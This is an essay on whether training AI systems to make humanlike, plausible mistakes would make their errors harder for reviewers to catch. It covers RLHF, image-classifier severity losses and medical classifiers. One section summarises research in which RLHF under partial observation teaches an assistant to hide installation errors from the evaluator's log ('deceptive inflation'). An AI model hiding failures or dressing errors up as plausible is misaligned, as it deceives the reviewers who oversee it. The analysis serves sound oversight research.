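# Could Training AI for Humanlike Mistakes Make Its Errors Harder to Catch?

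## What a humanlike mistake is and why someone would train for it

A humanlike mistake is an error by an artificial intelligence (AI) system that a competent person could plausibly have made. It can resemble human error in where it occurs, as when a system fails on hard questions but not easy ones, or in its form, as when a bookkeeping program swaps two digits on an invoice. An odd mistake is one that no competent person would make, such as mistaking a cat for a dog. AI systems make both kinds, so many uses of them depend on a reviewer, who decides whether to accept the output. Reviewers learned to catch mistakes mostly by watching other people make them, so some security researchers have proposed training AI systems to make mistakes the way people do. But reviewers may also be more likely to miss errors that seem natural to them.

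### The proposal

Security technologist Bruce Schneier and data scientist Nathan Sanders made the case in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* (2025), published in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. They begin with the checks that people have developed over the centuries against one another's errors. Casinos rotate their dealers because people start making mistakes when they do one task for too long. Hospital staff write on a patient's limb before surgery and count the instruments so that none is left inside the body. They also cite double-entry bookkeeping and appeal courts.

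People can build such checks because they can guess roughly when and where a person will err. Human errors tend to come at the edge of what someone knows. They cluster, so one calculus mistake suggests others on similar questions, and they become more common with fatigue and distraction. Someone who is bad at calculus will also often answer a calculus question with "I don't know".

Schneier and Sanders saw none of this in the language models of early 2025 (programs that learn from huge amounts of text to produce new text). Errors came at seemingly random times and were spread evenly across subjects. A model might be as likely to get a calculus question wrong as to claim that cabbages eat goats, and it would sound equally confident both times. Errors spread this way are harder to catch. Suppose a reviewer has time to check only a tenth of a model's answers. If half the errors are in the hardest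 tenth, checking those answers gives the reviewer a chance to catch half the errors. If the errors are spread evenly, any tenth of the answers contains about a tenth of the errors, and finding one gives no hint of where the next one is.

This leads them to suggest two lines of research, engineering models that make more humanlike mistakes and building new checks for the mistakes models already make. One such check is to ask a model the same question many times in slightly different words and combine the answers, which no human expert would put up with. To make mistakes more humanlike, they point to a training method that rewards a model when people approve of its answers, and they suggest penalising less intelligible mistakes more heavily.

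The essay contains no experiment on either idea. It also only implies that humanlike errors would be easier to catch. Schneier and Sanders write that existing safeguards will apply to AI output to the extent that AI errors resemble ours. A United Nations University blog post restating their argument explicitly describes humanlike mistakes as "easier to catch with existing safeguards".

### Where an error falls and what it looks like

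Clustering, the edge of knowledge and the honest "I don't know" all concern where errors fall, or how predictable they are. The suggested penalty on unintelligible mistakes changes what errors look like, or how plausible they are. Training could satisfy that penalty completely while the errors stayed as scattered as before. "Intelligible" can be read more broadly, since a reader may find a mistake intelligible precisely because the question was hard, but a rater who sees only one answer is mostly judging that answer.

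Predictability can make a mistake easier for a reviewer to catch, while plausibility can make it harder. If an accountant knows that a tax-advice program goes wrong only on foreign income, she will redo every foreign-income answer by hand, however good it looks. If the program can go wrong anywhere, and its wrong figures are always about the right size, she has no reason to question any particular one. Some of the checks in Schneier and Sanders's essay need only predictability. A nurse counts the instruments after every operation, and the count reveals a missing clamp whether or not the lapse was a natural one. Copyediting, which the essay also mentions, works only if the editor notices something wrong.

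Some direct evidence suggests that plausibility makes errors harder for reviewers to catch. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), a qualitative study of errors in exchanges between people and language models, concluded that fluent language and citations can hide factual errors from human evaluators. The conclusion rests on the researchers' own coding of those exchanges, so it supports the direction of the effect but provides little evidence of its size.

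Odd errors can be hard to catch, though. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's rule that machines should fail obviously calls for failures that a reviewer notices without having to search, and odd errors don't always meet that standard. The mathematician Terence Tao gave an example in 2025, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Terence Tao*. A reader can usually tell quickly that a bad human proof is bad, because it contains basic mistakes. Tao said AI-generated proofs can look "superficially flawless", with errors that are subtle until someone finds them and then turn out to be "really stupid", mistakes no human would have made. He put part of the blame on reinforcement learning, which had trained the models to produce text that looks correct.

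### How a reward comes to depend on an impression

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. The system acts and receives a numerical score, called the reward, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score comes from people's judgements, so the model learns to produce outputs that people rate highly.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early version, in which a simulated figure learned to do a backflip. At first the figure moved at random. From time to time a person watched two short clips of it and picked the one that looked more like a backflip. The program fitted a function that best explained the picks, used reinforcement learning to score well on that function, and then showed the person new pairs for which its predictions were least certain. The training took about 900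 picks and less than an hour of the person's time. Researchers now call the fitted function a reward model. It predicts human ratings and is used in place of the person during training. To train a chatbot, people compare pairs of answers instead of clips.

The standard assumption about the picks is that a person prefers A to B with probability

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(G(A) − G(B)))),

where G is the true worth of each option and β measures how consistent the person is. Two options of equal worth give a coin toss. If β times the difference in worth is 2, the person picks the better option about 88% of the time. With enough picks, the formula runs backwards and recovers the differences in worth. All of this supposes that the person can see what matters. In another of OpenAI's tasks, a robot hand was supposed to grasp an object. It learned instead to hover in front of the camera, blocking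 the view in such a way that evaluators thought it had taken hold. The researchers fixed that case by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the evaluators judge depth.

Schneier and Sanders don't specify which kind of reward they mean. To penalise a mistake for being unintelligible, someone must first know that it is a mistake, which requires ground truth, a correct answer known independently of anyone's impression of the output. Their example of the technique, a thumbs-up from a human evaluator, doesn't require ground truth. The table compares the two schemes using invented scores.

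| Answer | Reward when ground truth is known | Reward when only the impression counts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 1 |
| Plausible error, unnoticed | 0.3 | 1 |
| Plausible error, noticed | 0.3 | 0 |
| Odd error, unnoticed | 0 | 1 |
| Odd error, noticed | 0 | 0 |

When answers can be checked against ground truth, training can reward a plausible error more than an odd one and a correct answer most of all, so there is always something to gain from getting the answer right. But partial credit for plausibility has to stay small, or training will favour plausible wrong answers over real attempts. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a plausible error 0.3 and an odd error 0. If a real attempt at a question has a 20% chance of success and otherwise ends in an odd error, it earns 0.2 on average, while a safe, plausible, wrong answer earns 0.3.

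If the reward depends only on the reviewer's impression, an unnoticed error earns as much as a correct answer. Suppose the reviewer accepts every correct answer but notices 40% of plausible errors and 90% of odd ones. A correct answer then earns 1, a plausible error 0.6 on average and an odd error 0.1. Correct answers still earn the most, but on a question the model cannot answer, it can only improve its reward by replacing an odd error with a plausible one, which makes the average reward six times as high.

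Developers can avoid the problem when a machine can check the answer, as in much of mathematics and programming. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that most such training setups use no learned reward model. Some give partial credit in proportion to the number of software tests a program passes, which rewards it for being partly right regardless of how right it looks.

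For tasks without such a check, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what RLHF favours when evaluators see only part of what happened. Their evaluator judges an outcome by how good it looks from the visible part. The reward model therefore learns this apparent value, G_obs, instead of the true value, G, and the evaluator overestimates the outcome by max(0, G_obs − G). A policy (a system's way of behaving) shows "deceptive inflation" if both its apparent value and the evaluator's average overestimate are higher than for the policy with the highest true value.

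In an example from Lang and colleagues, an assistant installs graphics software while the evaluator reads only the log. The assistant can add a command that discards error messages. If an installation is then missing from the log, the evaluator can't tell whether the assistant never tried it or tried and failed. If the evaluator thinks hidden failures are unlikely enough, RLHF ends up training the assistant to hide errors. Too much suspicion also causes a problem. If the evaluator takes a lack of log output to mean that the assistant did nothing, training favours long, unnecessary logs, a fault that Lang and colleagues call "overjustification".

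Lang and colleagues prove that when what the evaluator sees is a fixed function of events, and the policy that looks best is not the one that is best, the policy that looks best must show at least one of these two faults. The theorem doesn't establish how often the two policies differ in practice. They are the same for an evaluator who knows exactly how the system behaves and reasons perfectly, but Lang and colleagues consider that case unrealistic. Wen and colleagues looked for a similar effect in human raters, but the meaning of their experiment is still disputed.

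An evaluator who sees the whole answer but lacks the time or knowledge to spot the error is in much the same position as one who sees only half the log.

### Correcting an error or disguising it

Suppose training makes odd errors disappear. They may have been replaced by correct answers or by plausible errors. An invented example shows why the difference matters. It uses the catch rate, which is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer rejects, and the miss rate, which is the share that the reviewer accepts. The two add up to 100%.

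A model gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong. Sixty of the errors are odd, and a reviewer catches 90% of those, missing 6. The other 40 are plausible, and the reviewer catches 40% of those, missing 24. The reviewer therefore accepts 30 wrong answers, along with all 900 correct ones. A developer then trains the model until it makes no odd errors.

| | Before training | Training corrects all 60 odd errors | Training makes all 60 plausible |
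|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 100 | 40 | 100 |
| Errors caught | 70 | 16 | 40 |
| Errors missed | 30 | 24 | 60 |
| Catch rate | 70% | 40% | 40% |
| Wrong answers among those accepted | 3.2% | 2.4% | 6.3% |

The catch rate falls to 40% either way, so a developer who measured only the catch rate could not tell a better model from a much worse one. Counting rejections is even more misleading. The reviewer rejected 70 answers before training and rejects 16 or 40 afterwards, and both drops look like progress. Only someone who knows which answers are wrong can count the ones that got through and see the difference.

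Real training would presumably do some of each. Every odd error that training corrects saves 0.1 of a missed error, since the reviewer would have caught the other 0.9 anyway. Every odd error that it disguises adds 0.5, because the chance of a miss rises from 10% to 60%. Training therefore breaks even only if it corrects five odd errors for every one it disguises: 50 corrected and 10 disguised leaves 50 plausible errors, of which the reviewer misses 30, the same number as at the start. In general the break-even ratio is

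(catch rate for odd errors − catch rate for plausible errors) / (miss rate for odd errors).

The ratio depends on how easy the odd errors were to spot. If the reviewer had been catching only 70% of them, the ratio would drop from five to one. If odd errors are as hard to spot as the ones in Tao's proofs, the reviewer may catch fewer of them than of the plausible ones, in which case even a pure disguise would help.

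Making errors more predictable can also change the result. Suppose training disguises all 60 of the odd errors and corrects none, but also concentrates the errors where the reviewer knows to look. If the catch rate for plausible errors then rises from 40% to 70%, the reviewer misses 30 of 100, no more than before. So the proposal could work without correcting any errors, provided that it moved them to where people expect them, which a penalty on appearance alone doesn't ensure.

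### How odd AI errors are now

Schneier and Sanders were describing the models of early 2025, and models have changed a good deal since. Ray Dillinger, commenting under *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* on Schneier's blog, pointed out that each generation of models makes different mistakes from the last, so anyone who adapts to this year's errors will have to keep adapting.

The claim about admitted ignorance is probably the most out of date. The testing company Artificial Analysis runs *AA-Omniscience*, a benchmark of factual questions that penalises wrong guesses and so favours models that decline to answer when they don't know. In autumn 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the top overall score, 54, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 gave the most correct answers, 68%. This suggests that declining to answer now makes a real difference between models.

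The kinds of errors models make have shifted as well. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (Richardson, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tested 38 models on 383 logic problems built to provoke known human fallacies. In a typical problem of this kind, the first premise is that either Mary has an ace and some other player has a king, or John has a queen and some other player has a jack. The second premise is that Sally has a king. Many people conclude that Mary has an ace, which does not follow. Models that stood higher in a public ranking of chatbots tended to have a larger share of wrong answers that matched the predicted human fallacy (a correlation of 0.36), but not a larger share of correct answers. That looks uncomfortably like the last column of the table above, though nobody had trained these models for humanlike errors, and a modest correlation across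 different models is weaker evidence than a change within one.

*Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) is the most informative comparison so far of both what human and machine errors look like and where they occur. It uses ARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that links them and applies it to a new grid. For each wrong answer, a language model searched for a small change to the correct solution program that would produce exactly that wrong grid. In one puzzle, the rule is to paint the least common shape red and the others blue. A popular wrong answer paints the rightmost shape red, which fits the first two examples but not the third. Picking the wrong feature in this way was the most common error among both people and models.

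They then trained classifiers to tell human errors from machine errors. For the model settings that solved fewer puzzles than people do, the classifiers scored between 0.68 and 0.77, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For the two that solved more, they scored only 0.57 to 0.63, which was not reliably better than chance. Yet people and models tended to fail on different puzzles. Success rates per puzzle correlated at only 0.30 to 0.34 between people and each model, against 0.49 to 0.82 between one model and another. So the better models made errors that looked human on puzzles where people would not have made them, which may be the least helpful combination for a reviewer. These findings call for caution because the program search reproduced only about half of the human errors and 51 to 63% of the machine ones, and the rest could be odder. The classifiers also worked from rough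 counts of program operations, and a human reviewer might see more or less than they did.

Other work from 2026 also found that people and models often make mistakes on the same questions. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) gave 142 people and 46 models everyday questions with two possible answers. Each question had only one wrong option, so errors could differ only in which questions they fell on. People and models got many of the same items wrong. Both answered correctly that soup on a stove gets warmer when someone turns the stove on, and both did worse when the soup was on the table. But the closest match to the human pattern was a small model with 61% accuracy, compared with 71% for people, and stronger models such as GPT-5.2, at 87%, matched it less well. In *The Shared Word* (2026), a test on Dutch word puzzles, models generally did better on the items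 that people found easier, but GPT-5.6 Sol still solved 72.5% of the 43 items that all three human judgements had got wrong.

Errors are also hard to predict because the same model may not fail the same way twice. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) ran models at least 30 times on each question and split the error into a part that was consistent across runs and a part that varied. The longer a model reasoned or acted, the larger the varying share became. Within one family of models, the larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Most of the models tested were from 2025, but people now give AI long tasks far more often than they did then.

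AI models also still make plainly odd errors. Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026), in *Cognitive Dark Matter*, asked three leading models of late 2025 for a small web application for practising chess endgames. The models wrote hundreds of lines of sound code around a draggable chessboard, but most often filled the board with illegal positions. Mineault and colleagues call such failures "alien", and concede that newer models may already avoid this one. They want AI systems whose failures people can detect and interpret, which is close to what Schneier and Sanders wanted, but they would train on the process behind human behaviour: eye movements, people thinking aloud, and recordings of brain activity. If a model learned to work through problems as a person does, its errors might occur where a person's do, as well as resemble them. The large datasets this training would need do not yet exist.

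## Image classifiers trained to make milder mistakes

Computer-vision researchers were training programs to make better mistakes well before Schneier and Sanders proposed the idea. An image classifier gives each picture one label from a fixed list, such as "husky" or "lamppost". Image classification is a good place to try the idea because people have already labelled the training pictures, so the training score can depend on the correct labels rather than on a reviewer's impression.

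### Severity as height in a tree

Bertinetto, Mueller and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Making Better Mistakes* that classifiers became far more accurate during the 2010s, but the mistakes they still made were about as severe as before. For a driverless car, mistaking a lamppost for a tree matters much less than mistaking a person for a tree. The usual score is the share of wrong labels, so it counts both mistakes equally.

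Bertinetto and colleagues measured the severity of a mistake using a tree of categories. Severity is the height in the tree of the lowest category that contains both the right and wrong labels. For example, if huskies and malamutes are grouped under "dog", and dogs and cats are grouped one level up under "pet", mistaking a husky for a malamute has severity 1 and mistaking it for a Siamese cat has severity 2. They tested their methods on two much larger trees. One has 608 everyday categories on 13 levels and comes from WordNet, a database of how English words relate to one another. The other has 1,010 kinds of organism on 8 levels and follows biological classification.

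A classifier gives every label a probability. Ordinary training lowers the cross-entropy, −log p(C), where p(C) is the probability of the right label C. This loss doesn't depend on how the classifier divides the remaining probability among the wrong labels. Bertinetto and colleagues tried two ways of changing the loss so that it does.

Hierarchical cross-entropy splits the choice of a label into steps down the tree. The probability of "husky" is the probability of "dog" times the probability of "husky" given "dog". Each step gets its own weight in the loss, the number that training tries to lower:

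L = −Σ e^(−αh) · log p(node at depth h | its parent),

where the sum runs over the steps from the root to the right label. With α = 0 every weight is 1, and the loss is ordinary cross-entropy. A larger α shrinks the weights of the deeper steps, so a wrong turn near the root costs more than one near the end. With α = 0.5, the choice between cat and dog counts 1.65 times as much as the choice of breed. For a label 13 steps down, the first step counts about 400 times as much as the last.

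The second method, soft labels, changes the target. Ordinary training aims for a probability of 1 on the right label and 0 on all the others. Soft labels move some of that probability to the right label's neighbours:

target for label A = e^(−β·d(A, C)) / Σ_B e^(−β·d(B, C)),

where d is the severity of confusing two labels, divided by the height of the tree. In the four-breed tree with β = 4, the target for a picture of a husky is 85% husky, 12% malamute and just under 2% for each of the two cats. This is partial credit for a near miss, and a smaller β makes it more generous.

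At strong settings, both methods made the average mistake milder and the classifier less accurate. The table gives the results for the 608 everyday categories. The last column is the number of mistakes multiplied by their mean severity.

| Training | Wrong labels per 1,000 pictures | Mean severity of a wrong label | Total severity per 1,000 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 316 | 6.97 | 2,201 |
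| Hierarchical cross-entropy, α = 0.5 | 372 | 6.58 | 2,450 |
| Soft labels, β = 5 | 373 | 6.62 | 2,469 |

### How extra mistakes lowered the average

Karthik, Prabhu and colleagues (2021), in *No Cost Likelihood Manipulation at Test Time for Making Better Mistakes*, retrained these classifiers and counted their mistakes at each level of severity. Severe mistakes were about as common as under ordinary training. The strongly adjusted classifiers made more mistakes overall, and the additional ones were mostly mild.

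Extra mistakes can improve the score because the mean covers only the pictures that the classifier got wrong. Suppose a classifier makes m mistakes with mean severity s, and training adds n more with mean severity t. The new mean is

(ms + nt) / (m + n) = s − n(s − t) / (m + n),

which is lower than s whenever t is lower than s. For example, a classifier gets 10 of 100 pictures wrong, five with severity 1 and five with severity 3, for a mean of 2. Training leaves all ten mistakes in place and adds ten more with severity 1. The mean drops to 1.5, an apparent improvement of a quarter, although the classifier is now wrong twice as often and still makes its five severe mistakes.

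The figures in the table fit this pattern. Per 1,000 pictures, hierarchical cross-entropy added 57 mistakes and 249 points of total severity. The totals would be the same if the classifier had kept all its old mistakes and added 57 new ones with a mean severity of 4.4, well below the old mean of 6.97.

So the training mostly turned correct answers into plausible errors, which helps nobody, rather than correcting or disguising the severe errors. Generous partial credit creates the same danger, and here it also arises when most of the training signal concerns the coarse choice.

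With a gentler setting, β = 30, soft labels left the error rate on the organisms at 44.0% and lowered mean severity from 2.43 to 2.35. But Karthik and colleagues found that Bertinetto and colleagues had shrunk the pictures in a way that hurt accuracy. Without that step, ordinary training got 40.4% of labels wrong and soft labels got 41.8% wrong. Total severity was also slightly higher with soft labels, so the gain disappeared once the baseline improved.

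Karthik and colleagues recommend averaging severity over all pictures, counting each correct label as zero, so that extra mistakes always make the score worse. Garg, Sani and Anand (2022), in *Learning Hierarchy Aware Features for Reducing Mistake Severity*, point out that this average is flawed too, because it rewards a classifier simply for making fewer mistakes. Twenty mistakes of severity 1 score worse than six of severity 3, even though all six are severe. Counting the mistakes at each severity level, as Karthik and colleagues did to find the problem, is safer.

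### Choosing the label with the lowest expected cost

Karthik and colleagues proposed leaving the training alone and changing how the classifier picks a label from its probabilities. Instead of taking the likeliest label, it takes the one with the lowest expected cost, an old rule from decision theory. The expected cost of answering k is

R(k) = Σ_j C(k, j) · p(j),

where p(j) is the probability that j is the right label and C(k, j) is the severity of answering k when the truth is j.

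In one of their illustrations, the most likely label is "rose" but the rule picks "bus". Invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose the classifier gives 40% to rose, 5% to tulip, 35% to bus and 20% to car. The penalty is 1 for confusing two flowers or two vehicles, and 2 for confusing a flower with a vehicle. Answering "rose" then has an expected penalty of 0.05 × 1 + 0.55 × 2 = 1.15, while answering "bus" has one of 0.20 × 1 + 0.45 × 2 = 1.10. Bus has the lower expected penalty because the picture probably shows a vehicle.

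Karthik and colleagues prove that the rule always picks the most likely label if its probability is above 50%, whatever the shape of the tree. Switching to another label that meets it at height h would create a mistake of severity h if the first label was right, and would reduce the severity by at most h if it was wrong. Since the first label is more likely right than wrong, switching would increase the severity on average. Neural networks tend to be very confident, so the rule leaves their answers unchanged for a large share of pictures.

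When Garg and colleagues applied the rule to an ordinary classifier of organisms, mean severity fell only from 2.39 to 2.33, and the error rate rose slightly, from 36.4% to 36.5%. The mean distance between the right label and the classifier's top five labels fell more, from 1.97 to 1.32. That could help a reviewer who picks from a short list of suggestions, but not one who sees only the top label.

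The rule also needs reliable probabilities, which training for milder mistakes can distort. With β = 4 and 608 categories, the soft-label formula gives the right label a target probability of at most about 8%, because so many wrong labels share the rest. When Garg and colleagues applied the rule to a classifier trained this way, its error rate rose from 39% to 83%.

Karthik and colleagues measured the average gap between a classifier's confidence and its actual accuracy. On the everyday categories, the gap was 1.6 percentage points after ordinary training and 57 points with soft labels at β = 4. A standard rescaling of the probabilities reduced the larger gap to 11 points. Confidence is one of the few clues a reviewer has to where the errors are. Badly scaled confidence may still rank the answers from doubtful to safe, but the reviewer can't read it as the probability that an answer is correct.

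Garg and colleagues made mistakes milder without adding any. They trained extra classifiers for the coarser levels of the tree, using the same internal features as the main classifier, and pushed the coarse and fine answers to agree. On the organisms, the error rate stayed at 36.4% while mean severity fell from 2.39 to 2.28. On CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 categories, the error rate stayed at 22.3% while mean severity fell from 2.35 to 2.24. Severity hardly changed on the everyday categories.

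This field counts fewer severe mistakes at the same error rate as success. For a reviewer, that result looks much like the earlier case of pure disguise, in which more errors got through. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because a mild mistake also tends to do less damage when nobody notices it. A self-driving car that mistakes a lamppost for a tree will still steer around it. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how much harder the milder errors are to notice and how much less harm they do, neither of which a severity score measures.

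### Penalising missed cancers

In medical images the harm depends on the direction of the error. A tree gives the same severity to calling a cancer harmless as to calling a harmless mole cancer. Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates (2026), in *Risk-Calibrated Learning*, give the two different penalties. They sort the labels into a benign and a malignant group and train on

L = M(y, ŷ) × cross-entropy,

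where y is the right label and ŷ is the classifier's current answer. The multiplier M comes from a severity matrix, a table with one entry for each pair of right and predicted labels. It is 1 if both labels are in the same group, 5 if the classifier calls a benign case malignant, and 20 if it calls a malignant case benign.

They tested the loss on four kinds of medical image and two kinds of neural network, ResNet-50 and the newer vision transformer. The baseline was focal loss, a version of cross-entropy that gives more weight to images that are hard for the classifier. In the table, each arrow runs from the result with the baseline to the result with the new loss.

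| Images and network | Malignant cases labelled benign | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Skin, ResNet-50 | 39.4% → 18.2% | 80.9% → 76.1% |
| Skin, transformer | 43.3% → 24.1% | 76.3% → 69.0% |
| Prostate, ResNet-50 | 9.1% → 6.2% | 63.6% → 69.3% |
| Prostate, transformer | 10.7% → 0.8% | 71.1% → 57.8% |
| Breast, ResNet-50 | 3.0% → 2.4% | 53.8% → 56.0% |
| Breast, transformer | 0.9% → 0.6% | 54.8% → 47.8% |

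On brain scans, both networks missed almost no tumours even with the baseline. Accuracy fell in six of the eight tests. The largest relative improvement, a 92% cut in missed prostate cancers, came with a 13-point drop in accuracy.

On the skin images, ResNet-50 missed 56 malignant lesions instead of 121, but it raised 252 false alarms instead of 176. Most doctors would probably accept 76 more false alarms to find 65 more cancers. It is less clear how much the total number of errors rose. The error counts that Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates report add up to 410 before and 417 after, a rise of 2%, but a fall in accuracy from 80.9% to 76.1% means about 25% more errors. These figures can't both be right, so the shift from missed cancers to false alarms is more certain than its size.

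With a penalty multiplier of 20 for missed cancers and 1 for false alarms, the classifier missed 3.6% of malignant lesions, but it did so by calling most lesions malignant.

A classifier can be given a similar preference without retraining. If p is the probability that a lesion is malignant, answering "benign" has an expected penalty of 20p and answering "malignant" has an expected penalty of 5(1 − p). The second is lower whenever p is above 20%. The theorem about confident answers doesn't apply, because the penalty depends on which way the mistake goes. Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates compared their loss with four other training losses but not with this threshold, so it is unclear how much retraining adds.

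### Correcting only the suspected odd errors

Baeza-Yates has worked on odd errors for several years under the name "non-human errors". In 2022, Baeza-Yates and Estévez Almenzar defined these as errors that a model makes and people don't (Estévez Almenzar, 2025, *Human Reliance on Decision Support Systems in High-Risk Scenarios*). They assumed that these would be the risky errors, because people are used to human errors and find others hard to explain and control. In their first test, a classifier of 37 cat and dog breeds made 241 errors, and Baeza-Yates (2026), in *The Limitations of Data, ML & Us*, counts eight of them as non-human. In one of the eight, the classifier mistook a Chihuahua for an Abyssinian cat.

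Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates (2026), in *Improving Model Safety by Targeted Error Correction*, built a system to find and repair such errors after training. It works in three steps:

1. An ordinary classifier labels the picture.
2. A second, much smaller model reads the classifier's probabilities and guesses whether the label is wrong.
3. If it suspects an error, a third model guesses whether the error is humanlike or non-human. The system leaves a suspected humanlike error alone. For a suspected non-human error, it switches to the likeliest label in the opposite group, for example from the likeliest cat to the likeliest dog.

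None of the three models has access to the right answer when the system is in use. The system leaves humanlike errors unchanged because the classifier's second choice might be worse than its first. But it passes these labels on without a warning, even though it has classified them as probably wrong. A warning could help a reviewer, particularly with plausible errors, which show no other sign of being wrong. Baeza-Yates's lecture slides include a version that outputs "I don't know" instead of switching labels, though only for critical errors.

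On 1,512 images of skin lesions, the system reduced total errors from 314 to 250. Non-human errors (here, any confusion of benign with malignant) fell from 220 to 145, while humanlike errors (confusions within either group) rose from 94 to 105. Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates call this rise "a positive outcome". They say the system caught severe errors, such as malignant lesions labelled benign, and at least moved the lesions to the right group when it couldn't fully correct the label. Their own breakdown of the errors doesn't support this explanation for skin lesions.

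| Error | Type in the study | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign lesion labelled malignant | Non-human | 153 | 75 |
| Malignant lesion labelled benign | Non-human | 67 | 70 |
| Benign lesion given the wrong benign label | Humanlike | 64 | 78 |
| Malignant lesion given the wrong malignant label | Humanlike | 30 | 27 |
| All errors | | 314 | 250 |

The whole improvement came from fewer false alarms. Missed cancers rose from 67 to 70, a change too small to mean much. Mix-ups between malignant types fell slightly, but they should have increased if the system had been moving missed cancers into the malignant group. The additional humanlike errors were benign lesions given the wrong benign label, many of which had presumably been false alarms before.

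Reducing false alarms is useful, since each one can lead to a biopsy and weeks of worry. But Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates describe the result as a 34.1% reduction in "dangerous" errors, even though missed cancers, the more dangerous kind, didn't fall. Their two methods changed the errors on skin images in different ways, which a single count of non-human errors doesn't show. The risk-calibrated loss missed fewer cancers but raised more false alarms, while the correction system reduced false alarms but missed as many cancers as before.

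The explanation does fit the prostate images. Missed cancers fell from 136 to 115 and false alarms from 55 to 52, while confusions between grades of cancer rose from 479 to 487. On the cats and dogs, the gain was again one-sided. Cats labelled as dogs fell from 848 to 705, but the number of dogs labelled as cats barely changed, from 995 to 997.

The error detector was weak. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.42 on skin, 0.32 on pets and 0.09 on prostate. Much of the benefit on skin may also have come from using broader categories. The original classifier put 85.5% of lesions in the right group and the full system 90.4%, but the same kind of network, trained only to tell benign from malignant, reached 89.4%.

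Most of the severe errors that disappeared were replaced by correct answers. For skin images, correct labels rose by 64 and humanlike errors by 11, a ratio of almost six to one. For prostate images, the figures were 16 and 8, or two to one. The break-even ratio was five to one with the invented catch rates used earlier, so the skin result would just pass and the prostate result would fail. Both conclusions depend on reviewers easily spotting the severe errors, which is doubtful for medical images.

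### Severe, odd and visible errors

Severe errors, which do a lot of harm or cross a major boundary between categories, aren't necessarily odd or easy for a reviewer to see, though the case for milder mistakes often assumes they are. Calling a cat a dog can be severe, odd and easy to see, which is probably why it is such a popular example. But in medical images, an error can have some of these properties without the others.

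Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates count every confusion of benign with malignant as non-human, though they concede that people make some of these errors on skin lesions too. Even dermatologists make many of them. In one study listed in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of artificial intelligence versus clinicians*, 12 board-certified dermatologists recognised 64.7% of malignant lesions and correctly cleared 65.4% of benign ones. *The Role of Machine Learning and Deep Learning Approaches* describes a test in which 112 German dermatologists had a sensitivity of 74.4% and a specificity of 59.0%. Image tests may contain harder cases than an ordinary clinic sees, and these doctors did not judge the same pictures as the classifiers, but competent people clearly do miss melanomas. By the 2022 definition, such an error is non-human only if people would have got that particular picture right, which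 nobody can know without asking people to judge it.

Errors can also be odd without being severe. Under the grouping by species, mistaking a Chihuahua for a Saint Bernard counts as humanlike because both are dogs. A biological tree puts dolphins far from sharks, yet swimmers confuse the two. Distance in a tree depends on how people organise categories, which only partly matches which ones they confuse easily. Bertinetto and colleagues acknowledge that their trees are not based on visual similarity, but the methods worked much worse with randomly shuffled trees, which suggests the original trees have some connection to it.

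Whether a severe error gets noticed depends on what the reviewer can see and what happens after the classification. Someone looking at a photograph will notice that a cat has been labeled a Labrador, but someone looking at a lesion may have no better idea than the classifier of what it is. As Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates note in their work on the risk-calibrated loss, a false alarm triggers another check, so a biopsy can reveal the error even if it looked plausible. A mistaken "benign" label may instead send the patient home. On skin lesions, then, the correction system mainly removed errors that a later check was likely to catch and left the missed cancers, which may get no later check.

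None of these studies tested human reviewers, so they don't show how often people catch any kind of error. Bertinetto, Karthik, Garg and their colleagues compared labels with ground truth, as did Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates in both of their studies. These comparisons can show whether a method corrected errors, made them milder or added new ones.

In *A Comparison of Human and Machine Learning Errors in Face Recognition*, Estévez-Almenzar, Baeza-Yates and Castillo (2025) tested people on a different task, judging whether two photographs were of the same person. Two face-recognition systems, with their scores averaged, had got 363 of the pairs wrong and 180 right. Three people judged each pair independently of the systems. Agreement among the people was moderate on the pairs the systems had got right, at 0.51 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, but no better than chance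 on the pairs the systems had got wrong, at −0.05. Many of the machine errors therefore seem to have been on pairs that people also found hard, although mistaking one person for another is a severe error in a police search.

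## Models trained on human errors and wrong answers

The image classifiers learned from correct labels, and the changed losses only penalized some errors more than others. A model can also learn from mistakes by copying chess games in which people blundered, worked solutions that contain an error, or bad advice. This is the most direct way to make a model err like a person, but it doesn't always produce the intended errors or confine them to the intended tasks.

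### Chess at a chosen rating

People have played over a billion games on Lichess, a free chess site that records every move along with the players' ratings, which measure playing strength. The average rating on Lichess was about 1,525 in 2020, and a player rated 200 points above an opponent wins roughly three games in four. Chess programs are now so much stronger than people that researchers can use them to determine which moves were mistakes.

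McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, used these records to build Maia. They took the neural network design of AlphaZero, a program that taught itself to win, and trained it to predict the move a person would make. There are nine Maia models, one for each 100-point rating band from 1100 to 1900, each trained on 12 million games. Unlike most chess programs, Maia doesn't search through possible replies before it picks a move, because searching made its predictions 5 to 10 percentage points less accurate.

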